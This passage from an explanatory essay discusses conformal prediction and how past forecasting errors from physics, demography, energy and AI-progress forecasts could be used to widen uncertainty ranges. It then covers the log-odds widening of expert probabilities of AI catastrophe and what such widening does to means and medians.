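The argument from the 11 gaps also underlies conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s. It is now popular in machine learning because it can put a range around the output of any model, however complicated. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly a forecast missed, such as the size of the error.
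2. Calculate the score for n past cases that played no part in building the model, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. For a range that may miss with probability α, find k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and take the kth smallest score.
4. Include in the new range every outcome whose score would be no larger than that.

The method guarantees that

1 − α ≤ probability that the range contains the truth ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

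where the upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. The proof is short. Suppose the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on up to the largest of the n + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks kth or lower is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Nothing in the argument depends on the shape of the error curve or the quality of the forecasts. Bad forecasts simply lead to wide ranges.

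With the agency's ten errors and α = 10%, k is 10, so the range extends by the largest error, 15%, to each side, from 170 to 230. For a 95% range, k would be 11, but there are only ten errors, so the method can guarantee 95% only with an infinite range. A finite range requires at least 19 past cases for 95%, 99 for 99%, and 999 for 99.9%.

These numbers are smaller than the 59 independent cases needed earlier for 95% confidence in a single record, because they give a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average across the records an analyst might have collected. With 19 cases, average coverage is 95%, but there is a 14% chance that the range from one particular record covers less than 90%.

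Conformal prediction can also produce an inflation factor. If the score is the error divided by the stated half-width, the kth smallest score is the factor that multiplies the new half-width. Shlyakhter's three physics sets contain 340 pairs, so k is 324 for a 95% range. About 5% of his errors exceeded four standard deviations, so the 324th smallest error is near four standard deviations. Dividing by the stated half-width of 1.96 standard deviations gives a factor of about 2.0, and his fitted curve gave 1.97. The conformal guarantee would not apply to his factor, however, because he had removed errors of ten standard deviations or more, and a new estimate might have an error that large.

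Dividing each past error by its stated range makes sense if forecasts with wider ranges have tended to have larger errors, because it keeps useful information about which forecasts are uncertain. Otherwise, dividing only adds noise, and the size of the error is a better score.

The guarantee also holds on average across all cases, not within each kind of case. A 90% range could cover 98% of outcomes in the easy four-fifths of cases and only 58% in the difficult fifth, so it could be too narrow for an analyst working on a difficult case.

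### Changing conditions and possible repairs

Forecasts rarely satisfy exchangeability, because the order of events usually matters. The condition is most plausible when many similar cases occur in a short time. The US National Hurricane Center, for example, sizes the cone on its storm maps to contain two-thirds of its track errors from the previous five years. A comparable record for energy markets or economies would take decades to build, and they change more over that time.

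Lee and Scholtes use a slightly different condition, that the series is stationary, meaning its statistical pattern stays the same over time. They also require the forecasting model to use a fixed amount of past data, because a model that uses more and more data may become more accurate, which would make its old errors unrepresentative. In one simulation they violated the stationarity condition with a series that wandered without returning to any fixed level. At ten steps ahead, the 80% ranges from past errors covered 71% to 73% of outcomes, compared with 67% for the theoretical ranges.

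An obvious repair is to give recent errors more weight. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani showed in 2023 how to do this within conformal prediction, and bounded the loss of coverage when the cases are not exchangeable. The possible loss is larger when the old cases differ more from the new one, and smaller when they get less weight. But giving them less weight also reduces the effective number of cases. If each error counts 10% less than the one after it, even an endless record counts as only nine cases, which is too few for a finite 95% range. Kaack and colleagues weighted the energy errors by their likely relevance, which improved the raw-error method in only some cases.

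Another repair adjusts the range after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès proposed the following rule in 2021:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here α is the intended share of misses, αₜ is the share used for the current range, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and missₜ is 1 if the last range missed and 0 if it did not. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss turns a 90% range into a 94.5% range, and a success turns it into an 89.5% range. In the long run, the share of misses approaches 10% even if conditions change in the worst possible way, but this can take many forecasts. With these settings, the guarantee allows the share to be off by up to 19 percentage points after 100 forecasts and by up to one point after 1,900. The rule may also require an infinite range after a series of misses.

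Newer work tries to protect against particular changes instead of every possible one. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) guarantee coverage under every change on a list chosen by the analyst, such as a different mix of easy and difficult cases. This deals with the uneven coverage described above, but only for differences that the analyst has thought of and that the past cases include, so it can't help with a kind of case that has never occurred.

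Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no outcomes from which to adjust the range and no record of similar cases to weight. An analyst who wants to use either method has to borrow a record from another field.

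## Choosing an error record for estimates of AI catastrophe

The error records that an analyst could borrow for estimates of AI catastrophe suggest different amounts of widening. Past errors in physical measurements suggest roughly doubling a 95% range, while those in population and energy projections suggest roughly quadrupling it. Forecasts of AI progress are closer in subject, but there are few of them, and many of their errors are in the same direction.

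### Why one outcome can't test a range around a probability

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, with a 90% range from 1% to 20%. The outcome cannot fall outside this range, because the range consists of probabilities and the outcome is a yes or a no. If no catastrophe happens, that favours a true risk of 1% over one of 20% by only 0.99 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the higher figure by 20 to 1, but there might be nobody left to revise the estimate.

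The range could instead describe how far the forecaster's estimate might move with better information. Researchers could check this by asking the forecaster again in ten years. They would be comparing an old opinion with a newer one, as Shlyakhter and Kammen did with energy forecasts, so they would miss any error that both opinions share.

A probability can be tested against how often the event happens, but the test is slow. Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 flights before Challenger's last had all returned safely. The chance of this was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the record slightly favoured the managers' estimate. The programme ended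 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Forecasts of measurable quantities provide evidence of forecasting error much more efficiently than probability estimates do, because a single outcome can fall far outside the stated range. Most error records therefore consist of forecasts of masses, populations and prices, even though the estimates that most need correcting are probabilities of disaster.

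### Records from outside AI

A good error record would have judges, questions and time spans similar to those of the AI catastrophe estimates, and enough independent cases to determine the widening factor. Every existing record falls well short on at least one of these criteria.

Physical measurements provide by far the most cases, but physicists measure things that don't change, so the widening factor from these measurements is probably too small for forecasts about society.

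Population and energy projections depend on human decisions, as the future of AI does. But their horizons were at most 13 years, and many of the errors had common causes. Longer horizons produce larger errors, but not necessarily larger normalised errors, since forecasters can widen their ranges to match. Surprises occur even over very short horizons. Brown's *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting* describes a RAND Corporation test in which 31 people forecast quantities in July 1970 for that December. The true answers tended to fall in the tails of their distributions.

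Estimated accident rates are the closest in form to estimates of AI catastrophe, because both are probabilities of disaster. In 1975 a US government study led by Norman Rasmussen put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate about one core should have melted. Five cores have melted, in three major accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Even if the estimated rate were right for accidents rather than cores, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The comparison is loose, since Rasmussen studied two American designs. Estimates for both reactors and the space shuttle were too optimistic, but three reactor accidents and two shuttle losses are too few to yield an inflation factor.

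### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-documented record of AI forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, ran in 2022. The tournament recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Over four months they answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. For many quantities they gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, so each of those forecasts included a 90% range.

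By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

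A probability converts to a normalised error if it is a tail probability, meaning the chance of an outcome at least as high, or at least as early, as the actual one. The error is then the point on the normal curve with that much probability beyond it:

x = Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a cumulative probability on the normal curve into a number of standard deviations.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | x | Experts' probability | x |
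|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 1.3 | 21.4% | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 1.5 | 25% | 0.7 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.8 | 43.5% | 0.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 2.0 | 8.6% | 1.4 |
| Average | 9.7% | 1.4 | 24.6% | 0.7 |

The tail reading is natural for the Olympiad, because the question asked for a year, but it is less certain for the test scores. Those figures may instead be the probabilities of a band of scores around the result. If so, the chances of reaching at least the bottom of the band were higher than those figures, and the errors were smaller than the table shows.

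These errors are not large. A 90% range reaches 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so it would have contained all four outcomes for the experts and three of the four for the superforecasters. But progress was faster than both groups' central forecasts every time. Subtracting the superforecasters' average error of 1.4 leaves errors with a standard deviation of only about 0.5, so their ranges were wide enough but centered on progress that was too slow.

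Four errors on the same side would be weak evidence of a lasting bias even if they were independent, since chance alone would put all four on one side one time in eight. These errors were not independent, because better language models raised all three test scores, and general progress in machine reasoning probably contributed to the Olympiad result too. If the average correlation were 0.7, an illustrative figure, the four errors would provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones.

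Other forecasts of AI inputs from the tournament also did badly. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, written the year after the tournament, reports that estimated computing power per dollar was already outside the forecasters' 90% range. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the forecasts with those that the research group Epoch AI derived from past trends. For the yearly growth in spending on the largest AI training runs, the superforecasters' 90% range was 6.4% to 11%, and Epoch AI's 80% range was 34% to 91%. The periods differ, because the tournament's figures cover growth up to 2050, but the ranges don't overlap, so they can't both be right for the same period.

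Forecasters made the opposite error on green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. Correcting all technology forecasts by the AI errors would have made these forecasts worse.

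The two groups were about equally accurate over the 38 questions, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about improbable events that did not occur. Such questions also make forecasters seem more accurate than they are, because someone who gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is 0.1% or 5% will look accurate in most short records.

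Short-run accuracy also showed no significant correlation with views on long-run risk, so it can't settle the dispute described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In that dispute, the specialists were more pessimistic, and four months of discussion barely moved either side. Short-run errors may still be relevant to long-run ones, since the participants' accuracy varied little, which makes any relationship hard to detect. But the result doesn't support trusting a low or high estimate of catastrophe because its author predicted test scores well.

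### One huge miss and several good forecasts

The tournament closed in October 2022, after forecasters had seen one very large surprise. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had asked professional superforecasters to predict the best MATH score in June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that their central forecast was 12.7% and that many of them considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%. The error was about 8 standard deviations if "extremely unlikely" meant a 5% chance, and about 12 if it meant 1%.

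Forecasts for the following year were much better. Steinhardt's own distribution put the 2023 MATH result at its 41st percentile and the MMLU result at its 66th, which are errors of −0.2 and +0.4 standard deviations. Forecasters in the 2023 contest underestimated progress again, but those answering *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, overestimated it. Their median was 76.3% and their lower quartile 70.7%, but the score was 69.6%. A quartile lies 0.674 standard deviations from the median of a normal curve, so the implied standard deviation is about 8.3 points and the error is −0.8 standard deviations.

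An analyst who measured the bias in 2022 and shifted every later forecast upwards would have made the crowd's 2023 forecast worse. Energy forecasters' errors reversed in the same way.

A survey of predictions for 2025 covers more quantities. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions of 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and an AI newsletter. Their median forecasts came without a group range, so the errors can't be normalised. Instead, the last column of the table shows the actual change divided by the change they expected. A value of 1 is a perfect forecast, and a value above 1 means they expected too little change.

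| | Starting value | Median forecast | Actual value | Actual change ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
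| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 |

The forecasts of test scores were mostly close, but those of revenue and public opinion were not. This matters for choosing a record because a catastrophe would be an event in the world, not a test score. The starting values also affect the result. A new model had raised the software score to 71.7% shortly before the forecasts, and the ratio is about 0.6 if that score is the starting point. Part of the revenue error comes from a starting figure that was several months old.

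The survey included four questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The company dropped one category, persuasion, and raised its ratings in the other three. The median forecasts had given those increases probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%. Three yes-or-no outcomes provide very little evidence about calibration. If the probabilities were exactly right and the outcomes independent, all three increases would happen 12% of the time.

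Three-quarters of these respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Half expected such AI by 2030. Their good test-score forecasts don't lend much support to those views, because the half who gave later dates forecast the scores slightly better.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly survey of AI specialists, economists and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel of 339 experts, who usually forecast a quantity by giving its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Most questions concern 2030 or 2040, but events have already overtaken some forecasts.

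In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), some 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours.

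Then, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the most famous of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

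If an event is given a 10% chance of happening by 2027 and it happens in 2026, it is at least 1.3 standard deviations early. That error is no worse than the superforecasters' average error in the tournament. Some of the panel's doubt also came from the prize rules rather than from AI. The rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, and many of the experts with low forecasts argued that this made 2027 almost impossible.

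A quarter of the experts gave the event at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited Google DeepMind's January 2025 statement that it was close to solving one of the problems, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed it. Wider ranges would have helped the experts with low forecasts, but so would giving more weight to evidence that was already public.

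Forecasters who considered the Riemann hypothesis by itself did worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s in July and still near 2035 just before the announcement. Someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, and it answered 0.05%, an error of 3.3 standard deviations. That answer became known because it was so wrong, so it can't go into an error record alongside forecasts that researchers collected in advance.

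The panel's other early results also show fast progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had 15 problems, so a score of 33% required only five correct answers.

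In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time at the end of the year. Task length is the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a starting value of 1.5 hours and median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. The research group METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

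A record made up of whichever questions have closed so far will exaggerate how often forecasters underestimate AI. A question about 2030 can close in 2026 only if progress is faster than expected, and if a forecast is too high, nobody can know until 2030. The same bias affects Olympiad gold, but not the tournament's test scores or the 2025 survey, which had fixed dates. A record avoids this bias if it counts a group of questions only after every deadline in the group has passed, including the deadlines of questions that closed early.

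### A shift in capabilities is not a shift in risk

Leaving aside the experts' figures for the same four outcomes, the forecasts with usable probabilities give nine normalised errors:

| Forecast | x |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2021, MATH score in 2022 | About 8 to 12 |
| Steinhardt, two scores in 2023 | −0.2 and +0.4 |
| Metaculus, MATH score in 2023 | −0.8 |
| Superforecasters in 2022, four AI outcomes | +0.8 to +2.0 |
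| Expert panel in 2025, Millennium Prize Problem | At least +1.3 |

Eight of the nine are 2 or less, and the ninth is far larger. This resembles the heavy-tailed records from physics, though one case is not enough to estimate the shape of a tail. It also limits the conclusion from the tournament. A shift of 1.4 standard deviations would have corrected the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts but done almost nothing for their 2021 forecasts, which also needed far wider ranges.

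An analyst could reasonably move general forecasters' AI timelines somewhat earlier, since those forecasters have underestimated progress in more than one period. The case for moving AI enthusiasts' timelines is weaker, because their forecasts for 2025 were close on most of the tests.

Neither correction applies directly to the probability of catastrophe. That probability depends on when very capable AI arrives and on what happens afterwards, and forecasts of test scores are mainly relevant to the first. In the tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 when told to assume that AI able to replace human labour or transform the economy would arrive by 2070. Even if they were certain of early arrival, then, their estimate would rise only by about that factor, whereas the experts' estimate was about eight times theirs. Most of the remaining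 disagreement must be about how dangerous such AI would be, which a record of test scores cannot correct.

### The reference-class problem

An estimate of AI catastrophe belongs to many classes, including forecasts about technology, long-range projections about society and expert estimates of rare disasters. Each class has its own history of errors, and nothing in the estimate determines which history to use. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

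The choice of error record can change the direction of the correction as well as its size. Engineers' and managers' records suggest that experts underestimate disasters. Someone sceptical of AI risk could instead use past predictions of the end of the world, all of which have been wrong. But that record is flawed, because no one would have survived to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

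| Record | Who judged | Years ahead | Independent cases | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | Physicists | None | Hundreds or more | 95% ranges about half as wide as needed |
| Population and energy projections | Official forecasters | 3 to 13 | Perhaps a few dozen | 95% ranges about a quarter as wide as needed |
| Shuttle and reactor accidents | Engineers and managers | Decades | Five accidents | Rates 1.5 to 1,500 times too low |
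| 2022 tournament, AI questions | Superforecasters and experts | Up to 3 | One or two | Progress 0.2 to 2.0 standard deviations faster |
| Survey about 2025 | Mostly junior AI professionals | 1 | A few | Actual change 0.2 to 2.3 times the expected one |

Choosing a more similar error record means having less data. Forecasts of AI progress are the most similar in subject, but the tournament's four results may provide little more information than one. Physics has the most data but the least in common with AI catastrophe. Narrowing the class further, to expert forecasts of AI disasters with deadlines far in the future, leaves no cases.

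Even the forecasters are hard to match to an error record. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that between five and nine AI specialists answered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's questions on when advanced AI would arrive.

### Should anyone pool the records, or borrow one at all?

An analyst who can pick any error record can get almost any widening factor, and will be tempted to pick the record that gives a welcome answer. Pooling every reasonable record removes that freedom. It also draws on a pattern found in nearly all of them, that stated ranges are too narrow.

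For a 90% range, Shlyakhter's curves give factors of 1.86 for physical measurements and 3.75 for population and energy projections. The superforecasters' four AI errors have a root mean square of 1.46, which serves as a rough factor if we attribute the errors to ranges that were too narrow. The geometric mean of the three factors is 2.2, but they differ so much that this mean is a poor guide to the factor for a fourth field, AI catastrophe. If the logarithms of factors follow a normal curve across fields, and these three are a fair sample, a 90% prediction interval for the next field's factor runs from 0.4 to 11.

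The first objection to borrowing is that this last assumption may be wrong. Nobody drew these fields at random, and AI catastrophe differs from them in ways that could matter. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Forecasters who know this may already have widened their ranges, in which case applying a borrowed factor would count the same doubt twice.

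Long-range AI forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, a source of error that short-range records hardly measure. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though a later deadline can't lower the probability. The same group's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress, entered into Epoch AI's model of AI timelines, implied a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Hadshar warns that this output does not represent the forecasters' overall view, since they did not choose the model's other inputs. Still, it is about 14 times the 3.75% that the group gave when asked directly.

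Although these are good reasons to distrust any particular factor, they don't justify leaving the range alone, which amounts to choosing a factor of 1. That choice assumes that people estimating AI catastrophe, who get no feedback, judge their uncertainty better than physicists and official forecasters did. This can be true of some careful forecasters, but it has to be argued for separately.

### Applying several records

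The most defensible approach is to try several records and publish all the results:

1. List the records before calculating anything, with a reason for each one included or rejected.
2. Take from each record the factor for the confidence level of the new range, and state how many independent cases support it.
3. Check separately whether the errors had a consistent direction, and correct for it only if its cause still applies.
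4. Show the range that each record produces, instead of a single average.

The tournament's forecast for advanced AI is a convenient example because it has a full range. The question described a system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to expose it as a machine. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. Measured from 2022, that is a wait of 38 years, with a range from 13 to 98. The range is almost symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so it is sensible to widen it on that scale. With an inflation factor Z, the lower limit becomes 38 ÷ (38/13)^Z years and the upper limit 38 × (98/38)^Z years.

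| Record | Correction | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
| Tournament's AI errors, treated as a lack of width | 1.46 | 2060 | 2030 to 2174 |
| Physical measurements | 1.86 | 2060 | 2027 to 2243 |
| Population and energy projections | 3.75 | 2060 | 2023 to about 3350 |
| Tournament's AI errors, treated as a shift | 1.4 standard deviations earlier | 2038 | 2027 to 2063 |

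The shift divides every waiting time by about 2.4. It puts the lower limit in the same year as the factor from physics does, but it moves the upper limit 57 years earlier, while the physics factor moves it more than a century later. The second and last rows are based on the same four errors, so they differ only because the analyst interprets those errors differently.

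## Widening a small probability on the log-odds scale

An analyst can widen a range for a waiting time on an ordinary logarithmic scale, but widening a probability that way can push it past 100%. The log-odds scale avoids this. On that scale, the inflation factor from physical measurements widens a 90% range of 0.1% to 10% to roughly 0.01% to 46%. With the factor from population and energy projections, the range excludes almost nothing. The average probability also rises, from 2.5% to 8% in the first case and to 21% in the second, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the danger.

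### From the stated range to a wider one

Suppose an expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at about 1%, with a 90% range from 0.1% to 10%. Stretching each side by a factor of 1.86 on the probability scale gives limits of −0.7% and 18%. Cutting the range off at zero removes the impossible values, but the new range then allows for an 18-fold error upwards and an unlimited one downwards, whereas the expert allowed for a tenfold error in each direction.

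The log-odds scale avoids this. The procedure has five steps:

1. Convert both limits to log-odds. Here ln(0.001/0.999) = −6.91 and ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20.
2. Find the midpoint, −4.55, and the half-width, 2.35.
3. Multiply the half-width by the inflation factor: 2.35 × 1.86 = 4.38.
4. Subtract the result from the midpoint and add it, which gives −8.93 and −0.17.
5. Convert back with p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), which gives 0.013% and 46%.

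The midpoint converts back to 1.04%, so the central estimate stays where it was.

A plain logarithm works nearly as well when every probability involved is small. A range of 0.001% to 0.1%, widened by 1.86, has an upper limit of 0.72% on either scale. For the expert's range, the two scales give about the same lower limit but different upper limits. On the logarithmic scale, a tenfold error in each direction becomes a 72-fold error, because 10 to the power 1.86 is 72. With the larger factor, it becomes a 5,600-fold error, which would raise the upper limit from a central estimate of 1% to an impossible 5,600%.

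| Scale | Widened by 1.86 (u = 1) | Widened by 3.75 (u = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.7% to 18% | −2.4% to 35% |
| Logarithm | 0.014% to 72% | 1 in 560,000 to 5,600% |
| Log-odds | 0.013% to 46% | 1 in 650,000 to 98.6% |

The expert's best estimate is often not the midpoint of the range in log-odds, and then it is better to stretch the two sides separately, as Shlyakhter did with lopsided population projections. Some people also answer 0% or 100%, which have infinite log-odds. Bates, in the survey-based essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, replaced such answers with 1% and 99%, so a respondent who had answered 100% counted as less certain than one who had answered 99.9%. For a risk that many people put below 1%, replacing 0% with 1% could also raise the result considerably.

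### Why the average rises

The range alone doesn't determine an average. That takes a curve, and the simplest choice is a normal curve on the log-odds scale, with its median at the midpoint and 5% of its probability beyond each limit. Numerical integration then gives the following:

| Factor | 90% range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% to 10% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 1.86 | 0.013% to 46% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
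| 3.75 | 1 in 650,000 to 98.6% | 1.0% | 21% |

The mean rises because a small probability can increase much more than it can decrease. If two equally credible experts each gave one limit of the original range as their estimate, the average would be 5%. Moving them to the limits of the first widened range lowers one estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point and raises the other by 36 points, so the average rises to 23%. The same mechanism produces the heavy tails in Taleb and Cirillo's model.

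Above 50% the effect reverses. If someone puts the risk at 99%, with the mirror image of this range, widening lowers the mean from 97.5% to 79%. As the factor grows without limit, every mean approaches 50%, because half of the curve ends up near 0% and half near 100%. An analyst who widened all estimates of AI catastrophe enormously would conclude that the chance is about even, whatever the experts had said.

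Even moderate widening makes the mean depend on the hardest part of the curve to check. In the second row of the table, the top 5% of the curve, where the probability of catastrophe is above 46%, accounts for more than 40% of the mean.

### Mean or median

Suppose a safeguard would remove the risk entirely and cost 5% as much as the catastrophe. It is worth buying at a mean probability of 7.8% but not at 2.5%. The median is 1% in both cases, so a buyer who looked only at the median would miss the difference.

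The mean is the right number for a decision like this, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, catastrophe will happen 5% of the time. The median is useful for other questions, such as what a typical expert thinks, or whether the risk is more likely than not to be below some threshold. Widening the range also doesn't move the median, so the median doesn't depend on a guess about the tail.

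Bates disagrees, arguing that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Forty-two people interested in AI risk gave probabilities for the six steps of a path to catastrophe. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by drawing an answer for each step at random from different respondents and multiplying the six together. The simple average was about 18.7%, but the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, was 1.6%. Slightly more than half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

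Bates is right that a single average hides this spread, and that finding out whether the risk is high or low could be very valuable. But 1.6% would be a poor basis for a bet, because catastrophe would occur in about 187 of 1,000 worlds drawn from this distribution, not 16. Drawing each step from a different person also assumes that the steps are unrelated. People who are pessimistic about one step are probably pessimistic about others, and accounting for this would raise the average. The respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk did average higher, at 23.2%.

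A stronger reason to be wary of the rising mean is that an expert's stated probability may already be a mean. Someone who would bet on catastrophe at 2.5% has presumably averaged over their own doubts. If they expected further study to bring them to 8% on average, they should say 8% now. Widening such a person's range should therefore leave the mean unchanged and shift the median.

In the example, holding the mean at 2.5% while widening by a factor of 1.86 lowers the median from 1.0% to 0.18%. The range becomes 0.002% to 13%, instead of the 0.013% to 46% that results from holding the median at 1.0%. With the factor of 3.75, holding the mean lowers the upper limit to 9.7%, slightly below the expert's original limit, and the median to about 1 in 64,000. The same factor can therefore more than quadruple the upper limit or leave it almost unchanged, depending on whether the central number was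 a median or a mean. Anyone who plans to widen a range should ask the expert for the range and, separately, the odds at which the expert would bet.

### Published estimates and what their ranges describe

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the best-known estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Participants gave single probabilities without ranges. Correcting a single probability requires a different method, fitted to past forecasts, but we can assume a range to see what widening would do. The table uses the same half-width for each group as the worked example, which allows for roughly a tenfold error in the odds in either direction.

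| | Median | Assumed 90% range | Widened by 1.86 | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.036% to 3.9% | 0.005% to 23% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.29% to 25% | 0.04% to 71% | 6.4% | 14% |

The experts' median is eight times the superforecasters', but after widening, the experts' mean is only about three times as high. Widening makes two groups that disagree look more alike because both ranges then cover most of the possibilities. With the factor of 3.75, both upper limits are above 95%. The table treats each figure as a median. If participants had already averaged over their uncertainty, as people giving betting odds should, widening should not raise the means at all.

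Most published intervals don't describe a forecaster's own uncertainty, so they are a poor substitute for an assumed interval. The tournament's report gives 95% confidence intervals, and for the total risk of extinction the upper limits are only two to five times the lower ones. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader remarks that the intervals look narrow. Another explains that they are intervals for each group's median forecast and don't reflect any forecaster's own uncertainty.

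Individual answers varied far more. Leaving out a few participants who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers on AI extinction ran from about 1 in a million to 37%. But this isn't one person's range either. People can disagree this much even when each is certain of their own answer, and they can all answer 1% while being very unsure.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an interval that is easy to misread. The study surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and showed them each other's answers between rounds. The experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The threshold for catastrophic harm was much lower than extinction, for example a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 95% interval runs from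 16.9% to 26.4%. Widening it by 1.97, the u = 1 factor for 95% ranges, gives 13% to 32%.

The interval only shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's average opinion. Surveying four times as many similar experts would roughly halve its width without anyone knowing more about AI. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. An inflation factor from physics corrects physicists' judgements of their own error, so it has no clear meaning when applied to a survey's sampling error.

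In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Murphy and colleagues found that the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each made up about half of the total variation. If the same were true of catastrophe estimates, a range based on disagreement alone would need to be about 1.4 times as wide (the square root of two) to account for both, before any correction for overconfidence.

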